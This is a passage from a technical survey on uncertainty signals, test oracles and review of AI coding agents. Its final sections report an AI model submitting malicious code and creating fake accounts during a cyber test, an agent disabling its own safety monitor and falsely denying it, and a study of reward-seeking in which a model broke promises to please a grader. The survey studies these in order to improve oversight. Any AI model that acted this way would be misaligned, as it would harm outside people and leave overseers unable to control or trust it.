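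Mutation analysis is also used on commercial software. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that writes tests to catch one chosen kind of fault. Meta used it for privacy faults in products such as WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram between October and December 2024. An engineer describes the concern, such as a past privacy bug, and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plants a similar fault in a piece of code. If the existing tests miss the fault, the model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant, and an engineer decides whether to keep it.

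From 10,795 classes (units of code), ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed all existing tests. It classified 4,660 of these as behaving differently from the original code, and wrote 571 tests that detected mutants. Almost half of these tests, 277, ran only lines that existing tests already ran, so a tool that aimed only for coverage would have discarded them. An earlier Meta tool that aimed only for coverage wrote tests for 32% of the classes but detected only 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH wrote tests for 5.3% of the classes and detected 15% of the mutants.

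Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered only 36% relevant, but they often accepted the others for covering an awkward special case. Acceptance ranged from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger, a gap that Foster and colleagues attribute to differences in team culture.

Equivalent mutants were easier to handle than theory might suggest. Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand and found that in 93 of them the only change was a comment. Some of these comments described a bug that the model had not planted. Such comments misled the model that judged equivalence, which found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. After the researchers removed the added comments and discarded identical copies, it found 96%, and 95% of the mutants it judged equivalent were equivalent.

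Like other tests based on what the code does today, ACH's tests miss bugs that are already there. The instructions to the model describe the current code as correct, which is a reasonable assumption for code that has been in use for years. If a model had just written the code, the same procedure could turn mistakes in it into expected outputs, with only the engineer who reviews each test to catch them. Correcting such a mistake later would make the tests fail.

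### How weak tests distort the AUROC

Most of the experiments on uncertainty signals in the earlier sections counted a program as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. If some of the passing programs are wrong, the AUROC measures how well a signal predicts test results, which may differ from how well it detects errors.

The simplest case is one in which the mislabelled programs get the same scores as others of their true kind. The following formula then holds:

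```
w = share of passing programs that are really wrong
v = share of failing programs that are really right

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − w − v) × (true AUROC − 0.5)
```

If *w* were 20% and *v* were zero, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.74, because the experiment would count its low confidence in wrong programs that passed the tests as mistakes.

Weak tests can also make a signal look better than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 programs pass, but 12 of the 60 are wrong, and the signal scores those 12 as highly as the correct ones. If the measured AUROC is 0.80, the signal separates the 40 failed programs from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.80, but separates the 12 wrong programs that passed with an AUROC of only 0.5. The true AUROC is (40 × 0.80 + 12 × 0.5) ÷ 52, or 0.73. This case is plausible because a fault subtle enough to escape the tests may also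 leave little trace in the model's uncertainty.

Calibration has a similar problem, but the direction of the error is clearer, because tests that miss bugs overstate how many programs are right. If 90% of high-scoring programs pass the tests but a fifth of those are wrong, only 72% of the high-scoring programs are right.

The results for small functions are probably less affected, at least where researchers used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to the original benchmarks. Kaddour and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro, where the labels are less reliable. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points. However, bad labels alone would not explain why the models' ordinary reviews of finished patches had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58. Even if 20% of the labels in each group were wrong, correcting for them with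 the formula would raise 0.58 only to 0.63.

Li's results for AI reviewers may need more revision. GPT-6 Sol rejected a median of 22.2% of the supposedly correct patches for SWE-bench Verified, close to the 19.8% that Yu and colleagues' new tests rejected on the same benchmark, though the patches came from different agents. Some of GPT-6 Sol's apparent mistakes may have been correct rejections. Confirming this would require checking those patches against stronger tests.

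### Planting faults to test a warning signal

A researcher could also plant faults in a program to test whether an uncertainty signal or an AI reviewer responds to them. The program and its mutant are attempts at the same task, so a signal that tracks only task difficulty could not distinguish them.

Little work of this kind exists. Among the studies of uncertainty signals described earlier, only the follow-up work on hidden states by Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues used planted faults. Its success on those faults did not carry over to programs written by models, so good performance on planted faults may not predict how well a signal detects a model's own mistakes.

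Planted faults would probably also make token confidence and the comparison of repeated attempts look better at finding errors than they are. If someone replaces `<` with `>` in a model's program, the model will probably assign the new symbol a low probability, and token confidence will fall. But when the model makes a mistake itself, it has usually assigned the wrong token a fairly high probability. Similarly, a fault planted in one of ten programs makes that program differ from the other nine, while a misreading of the task may affect all ten.

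The test is fairer for an AI reviewer, because the reviewer has to judge finished code whoever wrote it. The faults would need to be as subtle as those that agents miss when they test their own work. Yu and colleagues' mutants come closer to this than swapped operators do, because each one had to pass the benchmark's original tests. Making them required starting from the developers' fix, so a team could build such a test from old changes it already trusts, but not from new code without an oracle.

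## From a score to a review decision

A warning signal saves work only if it changes which code people read. The simplest way to use one is selective acceptance, in which a team ranks its changes by score, reviews the riskiest and accepts the rest unread. Two numbers describe the result:

```
coverage            = changes accepted unread ÷ all changes
accepted error rate = wrong changes accepted unread ÷ changes accepted unread
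```

### A thousand changes and time for three hundred

Suppose coding agents submit 1,000 changes, 200 of them wrong, and the team has time to review 300. It accepts the other 700 without review, so coverage is 70%. Assume for now that reviewers catch every error in the changes they read. If they pick changes at random, they catch 60 errors on average. The other 140 are among the 700 accepted changes, so the accepted error rate is 20%, the same as with no review.

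To see how much a score helps, assume that the risk scores of right and wrong changes follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. The curve for right changes is centred on 0 and the curve for wrong changes on *d*, both measured in standard deviations. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*, then:

```
AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

right changes above the cut-off t = 800 × Φ(−t)
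wrong changes above the cut-off t = 200 × Φ(d − t)
```

The team chooses *t* so that the last two lines add up to 300. An AUROC of 0.65 means a *d* of 0.54, and an AUROC of 0.85 means a *d* of 1.47. The last two columns of this table show how many changes the team would have to review to bring the accepted error rate down to 10% or 5%:

| AUROC | Errors caught in 300 reviews | Accepted error rate | Reviews needed for 10% | Reviews needed for 5% |
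|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 60 | 20% | All 1,000 | All 1,000 |
| 0.65 | 92 | 15% | 780 | 990 |
| 0.85 | 145 | 8% | 215 | 460 |

With a score whose AUROC is 0.65, the same 300 reviews find about 50% more errors. But the score can't clear many changes for use without review. A team that wanted errors in at most 5% of unread changes would have to read nearly all of them. The exact number, 990, depends on the tails of the curves, where real scores are least likely to match the assumption.

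Functional entropy came close to 0.85 on programming-contest problems, but ordinary reviews of coding agents' patches, which are closest to real work, reached at most 0.58. At 0.58, 300 reviews would catch about 76 errors. Scores can also do worse than random choice, as CodeLlama's did on BigCodeBench.

People also miss errors in code they read. If reviewers caught only 60% of them, they would find 87 errors instead of 145 at an AUROC of 0.85. The riskiest changes may take longer to review. If each took twice as long as an average change, the team could read only 150 of them and would catch about 97 errors, even with perfect reviewers.

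### When errors differ in cost

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose that 180 of the 200 errors are ordinary and do 1 unit of harm each, while the other 20 are serious and do 50 units each. If serious and ordinary errors have similar scores, a score with an AUROC of 0.85 helps find both. But the model might be overconfident on the serious errors, so that they have the same scores as correct changes. The overall AUROC could still be 0.85 if the score detected ordinary errors slightly better.

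| How the team picks 300 changes | Ordinary errors caught | Serious errors caught | Cost of missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54 | 6 | About 830 |
| AUROC 0.85, both kinds of error score alike | 131 | 14.5 | About 320 |
| AUROC 0.85, serious errors score like correct changes | 144 | 3.8 | About 850 |

When the serious errors are overconfident failures, the team catches more than twice as many errors by using the score as it would by picking at random, but the errors it misses do slightly more harm than those missed by random picking. This is because the score fills the review queue with ordinary errors, leaving out some of the serious ones that random picking would have found.

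A team can reduce this problem by ranking changes by the expected benefit of a review:

```
benefit = chance the change is wrong × cost of the error
          × chance that a reviewer catches it
```

A change to login code with a 5% chance of an error that would do 50 units of harm should be reviewed before a change to a report's layout with a 40% chance of an error that would do 1 unit. Ranking changes this way requires calibrated probabilities as well as the correct order from most to least likely to contain an error. If the true chance of an error in the login change were 0.5%, the layout change should be reviewed first.

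Even when scores are calibrated across all changes, they still understate the chance of error in overconfident failures. Knowing which code is sensitive can help more than the score. Suppose all 20 serious errors are in 100 changes that affect payments or permissions. A team that reviews those 100 changes and 200 others chosen at random leaves missed errors costing only 140 units.

### What recalibration changes

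In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested whether recalibrating a score leads to better decisions about which predictions to accept. Their seven models classified existing code instead of writing it. One task was to detect security vulnerabilities in C functions, and the other was to decide whether a program had a defect and of what kind. They tried 13 uncertainty signals with three methods of recalibration. To measure the decisions, they plotted the accuracy of the accepted predictions against the share rejected and took the area under the curve.

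For the model CodeBERT on the vulnerability task, recalibration cut the expected calibration error of an entropy score from 12.9% to about 2.2%, but the area under the curve stayed at about 0.754. On the defect task, it cut the calibration error of another signal from 72.1% to 0.1%, but that signal was still worse than the best signals for selecting predictions. The usual recalibration methods rescale a score without reversing its order, so they leave almost the same predictions above any cut-off.

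Isotonic regression can even make the selection of changes to review worse, because it can give the same probability to changes with different original scores. If the changes ranked from 200th to 500th all got the same probability, a team with time for 300 reviews would have to choose about 100 of those changes arbitrarily. The team could avoid this by using the original scores to break ties.

Fitting separate curves for different kinds of change can alter the ranking, because two changes with the same score can then receive different probabilities. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* tested this with 14 open models that fixed bugs, fixed vulnerabilities or revised code in response to review comments. The method groups similar examples and applies Platt scaling within each group. It worked best when the score was the minimum token probability.

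Of CodeLlama-70B's bug fixes, 40.5% exactly matched the human version. Calibrated scores based on whole-sequence probabilities never exceeded 0.44, close to that overall rate, so they offered almost no way to pick out the better fixes. Scores based on the least certain tokens supported cut-offs of up to 0.73, and the share of matching fixes above a cut-off was roughly equal to the cut-off or higher. Exact matching is a strict standard because it counts a correct fix as wrong if it is written differently.

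Calibration was harder for review comments because they ask for varied changes and because the test examples differed from those used to fit the curves. With one curve for all examples, CodeLlama-70B's expected calibration error was 0.21 even with the minimum token probability. Separate curves cut it to 0.10. Choosing good settings for them took 20% to 40% of the 900 new examples, or 180 to 360 revisions with known outcomes.

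### Promising a limit on accepted errors

Recalibration estimates how often accepted code will be wrong, but it doesn't guarantee a limit. Other methods do, under certain assumptions. They use a *calibration set*, a collection of examples with known outcomes, to choose a cut-off. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, apply this idea to selective acceptance, aiming for:

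```
P(accepted error rate ≤ target) ≥ 1 − δ
```

Here δ is the chance that the calibration set was misleading, which they set to 10%. For each possible cut-off, they count the wrong programs among the calibration programs that score above it. They then calculate the highest true error rate reasonably consistent with that count, and use the lowest cut-off that keeps this rate within the target.

If 10 of 100 accepted programs are wrong, for example, the upper limit on the error rate at 90% confidence is about 15%. If 100 of 1,000 are wrong, it is about 11%. To promise an error rate of at most 1% at the same confidence, a team would need at least 230 accepted programs in its calibration set, all correct. These figures apply to a single cut-off chosen in advance. Trying several makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the method then requires stronger evidence.

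Jeong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, using the length-normalised log-probability as the score:

| Tasks | Target error rate | Error rate, all programs | Error rate, accepted programs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

On APPS, the method halved the error rate but rejected two-thirds of the programs. On MBPP and Mercury, the programs already met the target, so the method accepted nearly all of them and brought no improvement. The HumanEval programs also met their target from the start, but the method rejected most of them, probably because the small calibration set left the upper limit too high.

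These targets are far too loose for accepting code unread. The definition of correctness is also loose, since a program counts as correct if it probably gives the expected output on at least 65% of test inputs. The loose definition made little difference on APPS, where 22.7% of accepted programs were wrong by the usual standard of passing every test.

A score that included test results did much better. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on MBPP, Jeong and colleagues averaged token confidence with the share of held-out tests that a program passed. The error rate fell from 49.1% to 14.5% at 57.6% coverage. But those tests came with expected outputs, so the score could not replace an oracle.

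*Conformal prediction* usually returns a set of outputs that probably contains at least one acceptable one, rather than accepting or rejecting a single output. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) gives code as an example, where an acceptable output is a program that passes all the tests. A reviewer would still have to find out which programs in the set pass.

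*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an approach from *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (2023) that removes uncertain parts of a program so that someone could usually complete the rest into a correct program. In one MBPP test, guaranteeing this for at least 85.5% of tasks meant removing 72% of the program's structure on average. Lowering the guarantee to 63% of tasks reduced the average removed to 3%. The partial program can show a developer where to work, but the guarantee doesn't cover the code that the developer or the model adds to fill the gaps.

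### When the promise no longer holds

All these guarantees assume that future tasks resemble the calibration set. Jeong and colleagues assume that the calibration examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future tasks. A new model may score its wrong programs higher, and a new codebase brings different tasks. Either change can break this assumption and push the error rate among accepted programs above the limit.

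Changes within one codebase are seldom independent. If an agent misunderstands a project's database, the same misunderstanding may affect fifty changes, which would then provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated ones.

The guarantee is also an average over all accepted changes. Suppose a team accepts 900 routine changes, 2% of them wrong, and 100 security changes, 32% of them wrong. Exactly 5% of the accepted changes are wrong overall, but that figure is useless to anyone responsible for security. A separate error limit for security changes would need its own calibration set.

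*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its cut-offs on held-out examples, using short answers instead of code, but claims no guarantee if the data change. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the cut-off after feedback on each output. This can help when conditions change, but someone has to find out whether the accepted outputs were right. With code, that may take months, or may never happen if nobody notices the bug.

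A team can get some of this feedback by reviewing a random sample of the changes it would otherwise accept. In the example with 1,000 changes and an AUROC of 0.85, suppose the team uses 270 reviews on the riskiest changes and 30 on a random sample of the rest. It catches about five fewer errors in total than if it had used all 300 on the riskiest changes, and the sample should contain two or three errors. If the error rate among accepted changes doubled, one sample of 30 might not show it, but ten samples would contain nearly 50 errors instead of about 25.

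### Letting the signal trigger a correction

A system can have the model rewrite an uncertain program instead of sending it to a person. When Rakasi and colleagues tested this with small models, it usually lowered the share of tasks solved. Rewriting helps only if the flagged programs are right less often than their replacements would be. If 60 of 100 flagged programs are right and rewrites would be right half the time, rewriting them all would leave only 50 right. Such a loss is likely when the signal mostly reflects task difficulty, because the model has to solve the same difficult task again.

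The first attempts also had an advantage in this experiment, since the model always chose the most probable token for them but picked tokens partly at random for the rewrites. The measured losses are imprecise because the HumanEval test had only 31 problems, so a drop of 3 percentage points was a single problem.

Rakasi and colleagues also tried changing how the model picks tokens when its uncertainty passes a threshold. They followed a method whose developers had reported gains, using thresholds learned from another set of code. This approach lowered the share of tasks solved in four of six set-ups and took roughly two to ten times as long as ordinary generation. They suggest using uncertainty to decide when to run more resource-intensive tests, but did not try this.

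*Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had more success by giving uncertainty a smaller role. Its system checks a program as the model writes it, line by line, using syntax checks and the example tests that come with the task. When a check fails, the model resumes from the line named in the error message. If that line is unusable, or restarting there keeps failing, the model resumes from the most uncertain statement instead.

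CodeLlama-7B solved 23% of the 164 HumanEval tasks with ordinary generation. Returning to the reported line raised this to 33%, and adding uncertainty raised it to 39%, or about ten more tasks. This comparison isolates the effect of uncertainty, but it covers only one older model and one benchmark.

The system used failed checks to detect that something was wrong, and uncertainty only helped it choose where to restart. A poor choice could waste a few attempts but could not by itself cause the system to discard a program that had passed its checks. On HumanEval, 86% of the uncertainty-based restarts that the researchers could compare with a reported error were within three lines of it. But HumanEval programs are short, so a randomly chosen line would often be that close too.

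### Showing uncertainty to programmers

A team could also show the score to the people who read the code, to help them decide where to look closely.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested token highlighting in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), an experiment with 30 programmers who used AI code completions. The completions had either no highlighting, highlighting on the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probabilities, or highlighting on the tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would edit. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the likely edits were highlighted. Highlighting the low-probability tokens gave no benefit over plain code.

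One likely reason is that many low-probability tokens are harmless. Predicting edits avoids some of these false alarms, but it requires records of programmers' changes. Edits are also an imperfect guide to errors, since people change code for style and overlook bugs.

Completing a short program differs from reviewing an agent's change across several files. Highlighting could also draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of the code, where the model's overconfident errors would be. Researchers could test this by planting faults in both high-risk and low-risk code, then comparing how many of each kind reviewers find per hour with and without the score.

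## Overseeing autonomous coding agents

Overseeing a coding agent means judging the long run of actions that leads to its patch, as well as the patch itself. A check on the finished patch may come too late, because some of those actions can't be undone. It may also miss actions that left no trace in the patch.

### Uncertainty over a whole run

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a general description of the problem. At turn *i*, the agent takes an action *Aᵢ*, such as opening a file, and receives an observation *Oᵢ*, such as the file's contents. The environment state *Eᵢ* holds the record of the run so far and the condition of any systems the agent can change. The uncertainty *U* of a run of *T* turns is then a sum:

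```
U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [ U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) ]
                    over turns i = 1 to T
```

The first term covers the task and the ambiguity of the request. The terms in brackets cover how unsure the agent is about its next action and how unpredictable the response is. If *U* is entropy, the formula is the chain rule, by which the entropy of a sequence is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each given the steps before it. The scores for single programs are a special case with one action, and most leave out the ambiguity of the request.

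No term can be negative, so the sum never falls, even when doubt about the result is shrinking. Suppose a program crashes and the agent considers three functions equally likely to be the cause. It runs the program, and the error message points to one of them. The agent could not have predicted which one, so the message adds log 3, or 1.10, to the sum, even though the agent now knows where the fault is. Oh and colleagues argue that a useful measure must account for actions that gather information, which averaging over turns does not do.

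Uncertainty about an action can also be harmless. An agent might start by reading the tests or by reproducing the bug, and either could lead to a correct fix. Two correct fixes may change different files. Oh and colleagues list this ambiguity as an open problem, because an uncertainty score can't distinguish an agent that lacks knowledge from one that has several good options.

Comparing repeated attempts works fairly well for single functions, but it takes a lot of compute when each attempt is a long run. Each repeat also has to start from the same state. A team can restore the code from a copy, but some of the agent's actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

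### Measurements on real runs

Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on simulated customer-service tasks, averaging each score over the run. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

In *GRUET*, Liang, Hu and Zhang (2026) found much the same for coding agents. They tested ten standard uncertainty scores with nine open models on five benchmarks, including two versions of SWE-bench where runs lasted about 40 turns. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the scores had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.58.

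Their own method did better, with an average AUROC of 0.75. On the two versions of SWE-bench, its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.76, depending on the model family. At each turn, the method samples 14 alternative continuations, splits them into steps and merges the steps that mean the same thing. Its score rises when the reasoning branches in many directions and when the tokens are uncertain. The agent never executes the alternatives, so they have no side effects.

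The method needs about 560 extra generations for a run of 40 turns. Liang and colleagues suggest sampling only at the first turn to reduce this number, but on SWE-bench that gave an AUROC of just 0.50 to 0.63. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

As with single programs, a score can do well just by recognising hard tasks. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested for this with runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. They trained classifiers to read the text of an unfinished run and predict whether it would fail. For comparison, they used two scores that ignore the run. One is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue, and the other is the overall failure rate of the model doing the work. These are the AUROCs for the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps:

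| Score | All runs | Runs on the same issue |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the issue | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Overall failure rate of the model | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Classifier, last eight steps | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Classifier, whole run so far | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The difficulty score did far better than the classifiers, even though it used no information from the run. Difficulty can't distinguish between runs on the same issue, and for those runs, knowing which model was working was more useful than reading what it had done. When the weaker of two models solved an issue and the stronger one failed, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly only 42% of the time, so they seem to have learned partly to recognise the models. Adding a classifier's score to the difficulty score and the model's identity brought no measurable improvement.

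These were text classifiers, not measures of the agent's own uncertainty, so the result doesn't directly refute Liang and colleagues. But the AUROCs Liang and colleagues report also pool different issues, and their method would need to pass the same test before anyone could treat it as a sign that a particular run has gone wrong.

The length of a run can be a misleading sign of failure. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), every agent's failed runs on SWE-bench Verified were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. A rule that stopped long runs would mostly stop work on hard tasks.

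A signal that could identify bad runs would be valuable. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the issue and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. Trying again can therefore fix many failures, but current predictors can't identify which ones.

### Doubt that later evidence resolves

Early warning signs may also be unreliable. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard research questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, none of the signals tested had a mean AUROC above 0.60. At the final step, stated confidence reached 0.85.

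The agents often switched from one line of search to another, so their early confidence applied to an approach they had since dropped. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, then rose to 95% after it combined the clues and found the right person. Stopping at the low point would have ended a successful run. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final answer and restarting if confidence in it is low.

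This advice may not apply to code, since Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews of finished patches did little better than chance. A research agent can often check a candidate answer against a web page, but a coding agent may find nothing that confirms its patch. Waiting until the end also doesn't help if an earlier action has already done damage.

Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, tested a system that predicts, before each action, whether an agent's next piece of code will run without an error. A small open model computes how probable the agent's recent text is, and a classifier uses those probabilities to make the prediction. When the predicted risk is high, the system blocks the action and tells the agent to plan again. On SWE-bench Verified, the classifier's AUROC was about 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence.

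This cut the share of actions that ended in an error from 21% to 15% and reduced token use by 14%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 49% to 44%. The system blocked 72% of the actions that would have failed and 14% of those that would have worked, or about 151 and 111 out of every 1,000 actions. Some of the errors may also have been useful. Agents often run failing code on purpose to reproduce a bug, so an error in one step is a poor sign that the task will fail.

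Stronger evidence will require better benchmark data. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four judge individual turns. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that current benchmarks are of limited use for testing uncertainty in agents.

### What a weaker reviewer needs

Teams may want a smaller or older model to review a stronger agent's work, because it costs less or they trust it more. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied when this works. Its main set was 154 runs by GPT-5.4 on real software issues. The benchmark's tests rejected 101 of the results, most often because the patch left something out.

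One agent was asked to make the web framework Django reject values other than True and False for a certain filter. It added a check that the value was one of those two, along with a test. Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check still lets 1 through, even though the patch looks right. A reviewer who sees only the patch has to think of that case unprompted. In a preliminary set, the smallest reviewer, Llama-3.1 8B, saw only the patches and accepted all nine that had omissions.

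Guo and colleagues then gave reviewers an organised summary of the changed code, the requirements and possible gaps, none of it independently checked. In another condition, they added the results of the benchmark's own tests. The table shows how often each reviewer rejected faulty and acceptable patches among 122 further runs:

| Reviewer | Summary: faulty / acceptable rejected | With test results: faulty / acceptable rejected |
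|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% / 75% | 98% / 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% / 66% | 96% / 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% / 44% | 91% / 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% / 41% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% / 19% | 90% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 62% | 100% / 0% |

With the summary alone, the reviewers rejected acceptable patches almost as often as faulty ones. Some larger models were stricter and others more lenient, but they were not consistently better at telling the two apart. The summary seems to have made reviewers more likely to reject patches without helping them identify the faulty ones.

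The tests whose results the models were given also decided which patches counted as faulty, which makes the models' near-perfect results less impressive. Guo and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what a reviewer could do with a reliable check. The results show that weak models can usually use decisive evidence, though Qwen-2.5 72B still rejected nearly half of the acceptable patches. Where a check gives a clear result, Guo and colleagues recommend applying it automatically instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

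Producing such evidence is harder without an oracle. Guo and colleagues built a review system that first rejects empty submissions and patches that introduce errors a code-analysis tool can detect. A model then writes a test from the issue and the patch. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then accepts the patch if the patched code passes the test and rejects it if the code fails. Unresolved cases go to Llama-3.1 8B.

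On 121 runs, the system rejected 76% of the faulty patches but also 66% of the acceptable ones. The automatic checks settled only 36 cases, and the model reviewer caused 19 of the 21 wrong rejections.

When a generated test passed on the patched code, the patch was acceptable 30% of the time, about the same rate as for all non-empty patches. A pass therefore gave almost no information, at least in this small sample. A failure was somewhat more informative, since the patch was then faulty 82% of the time, compared with about 70% for all non-empty patches.

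### An operating system built around oracles

An agent can do much more when it has good ways to check its work. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a small operating system written entirely by Claude Sonnet 5, working as a coding agent. The agent also wrote the compiler and other tools that turn the source code into a running system. A person set the goals and answered questions but wrote no code.

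The project used three kinds of oracle. An expected-output oracle compares a result with a stated answer. One such test started the whole machine, typed commands and compared the text it printed with the expected text. A differential oracle applies differential testing, as when the agent checked its own tool's output byte for byte against that of an established one. A fixed-point oracle applies the system to itself:

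```
stage 1 = the agent's tools, compiled by an existing compiler
stage 2 = the same source code, compiled by stage 1
stage 3 = the same source code, compiled by stage 2

accept only if stage 2 and stage 3 are identical
```

This last check needs no expected output or second program. It can miss a fault in a feature that the tools' own source code doesn't use, so the agent also tested the operating system that the tools built.

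Monperrus counted 127 defects in the record of the work. Of these, 25 first appeared when the agent ran one of its scripted oracles. Many others appeared when code failed to compile or when the agent reread its own work, often while investigating another failure. The agent ran the scripted oracles 125 times, and 23 runs failed, all of them expected-output tests. The fixed-point check, which served mainly to confirm the result, passed both times it ran.

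Of the 113 defects in the system itself, 45 produced no error message. One made the compiler miscalculate positions in a list. A test that wrote a list and read it back still passed, because both operations used the same wrong positions. The fault appeared only when a program read a list from an independent source, the Linux operating system.

Another 12 defects were in the testing tools, and some commands printed a success message after a step had failed. The agent wrote its own oracles, which carries the risk already described for agents that write their own tests. The count also leaves out any defects that nobody found. Because this is a single project, it shows what an agent can build with strong checks, but not how often an agent would succeed.

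### Competent work that nobody wanted

All of these checks test whether the code does what someone asked for, so they can miss actions the agent should not have taken. A version of the list program could return every right answer and also delete a file. It would pass every test of its answers, and the model's uncertainty might have been zero when it wrote the deletion. Low uncertainty would show only that the model was likely to write that code.

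In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had internet access. According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

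A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model may therefore answer correctly when asked whether an action is acceptable, then take an unacceptable action anyway.

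The other case involved ordinary programming work at OpenAI. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 6 an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitoring while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI has not determined whether the agent followed instructions too zealously or tends to evade monitoring.

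The code could have worked perfectly, but the agent was wrong to remove the monitor and give a false report. Both faults can be checked without knowing why the agent acted as it did. A record of the run kept outside the agent's control shows whether monitoring was on, and a reviewer can compare that record with the agent's account. This check works even if no test can establish whether the code is correct.

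It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether it broke a rule by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so an agent that breaks a rule may have lost track of it. The company now monitors whole runs, which can reveal patterns that single actions don't. But for actions that can't be undone, limiting what the agent can do is safer than relying on any estimate of its confidence or motives.

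### When the score becomes a target

If an uncertainty signal predicts errors well, developers may be tempted to train a model to score better on it. The model could improve its score by writing better code, but it could also do so without making fewer errors, and the signal would then no longer be a useful warning. For example, training that rewarded agreement between repeated attempts would reward ten copies of the same wrong program as much as ten copies of a correct one. Training that rewarded high token probabilities would favour predictable code, whether or not it was correct.

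A model may also learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, such a model behaves just like one that tries to help the user. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers, then measured how differently the copies behaved.

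The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
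| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. The same tendency rose on average across 14 coding evaluations of simple style choices, such as which kind of loop to use, though it varied between evaluations. These results show that a model can learn to follow its beliefs about the grader even when they conflict with what its developers want, but they don't show how the released o3 would behave.

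An AI reviewer's approval is especially vulnerable to this pressure, because the reviewer can approve a patch that only looks right. Training a model's stated confidence without an oracle has the same weakness, because the training can only reward confidence that sounds appropriate.

Some checks are harder to pass with code that only looks correct, because they depend on what the code does. One such check is to run the program and a trusted older version on newly generated inputs and see whether their outputs match. Proven metamorphic relations and computer-checked proofs have the same advantage if they express what people want. A fixed set of tests is weaker because an agent can revise a patch until it passes without making it correct.

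Developers can watch for this problem by keeping some checks out of training. If results improve on the checks used in training but not on the withheld ones, the model is learning to satisfy the checks rather than to write better code. The comparison stays informative only while nobody uses results from the withheld checks to choose or adjust the model.
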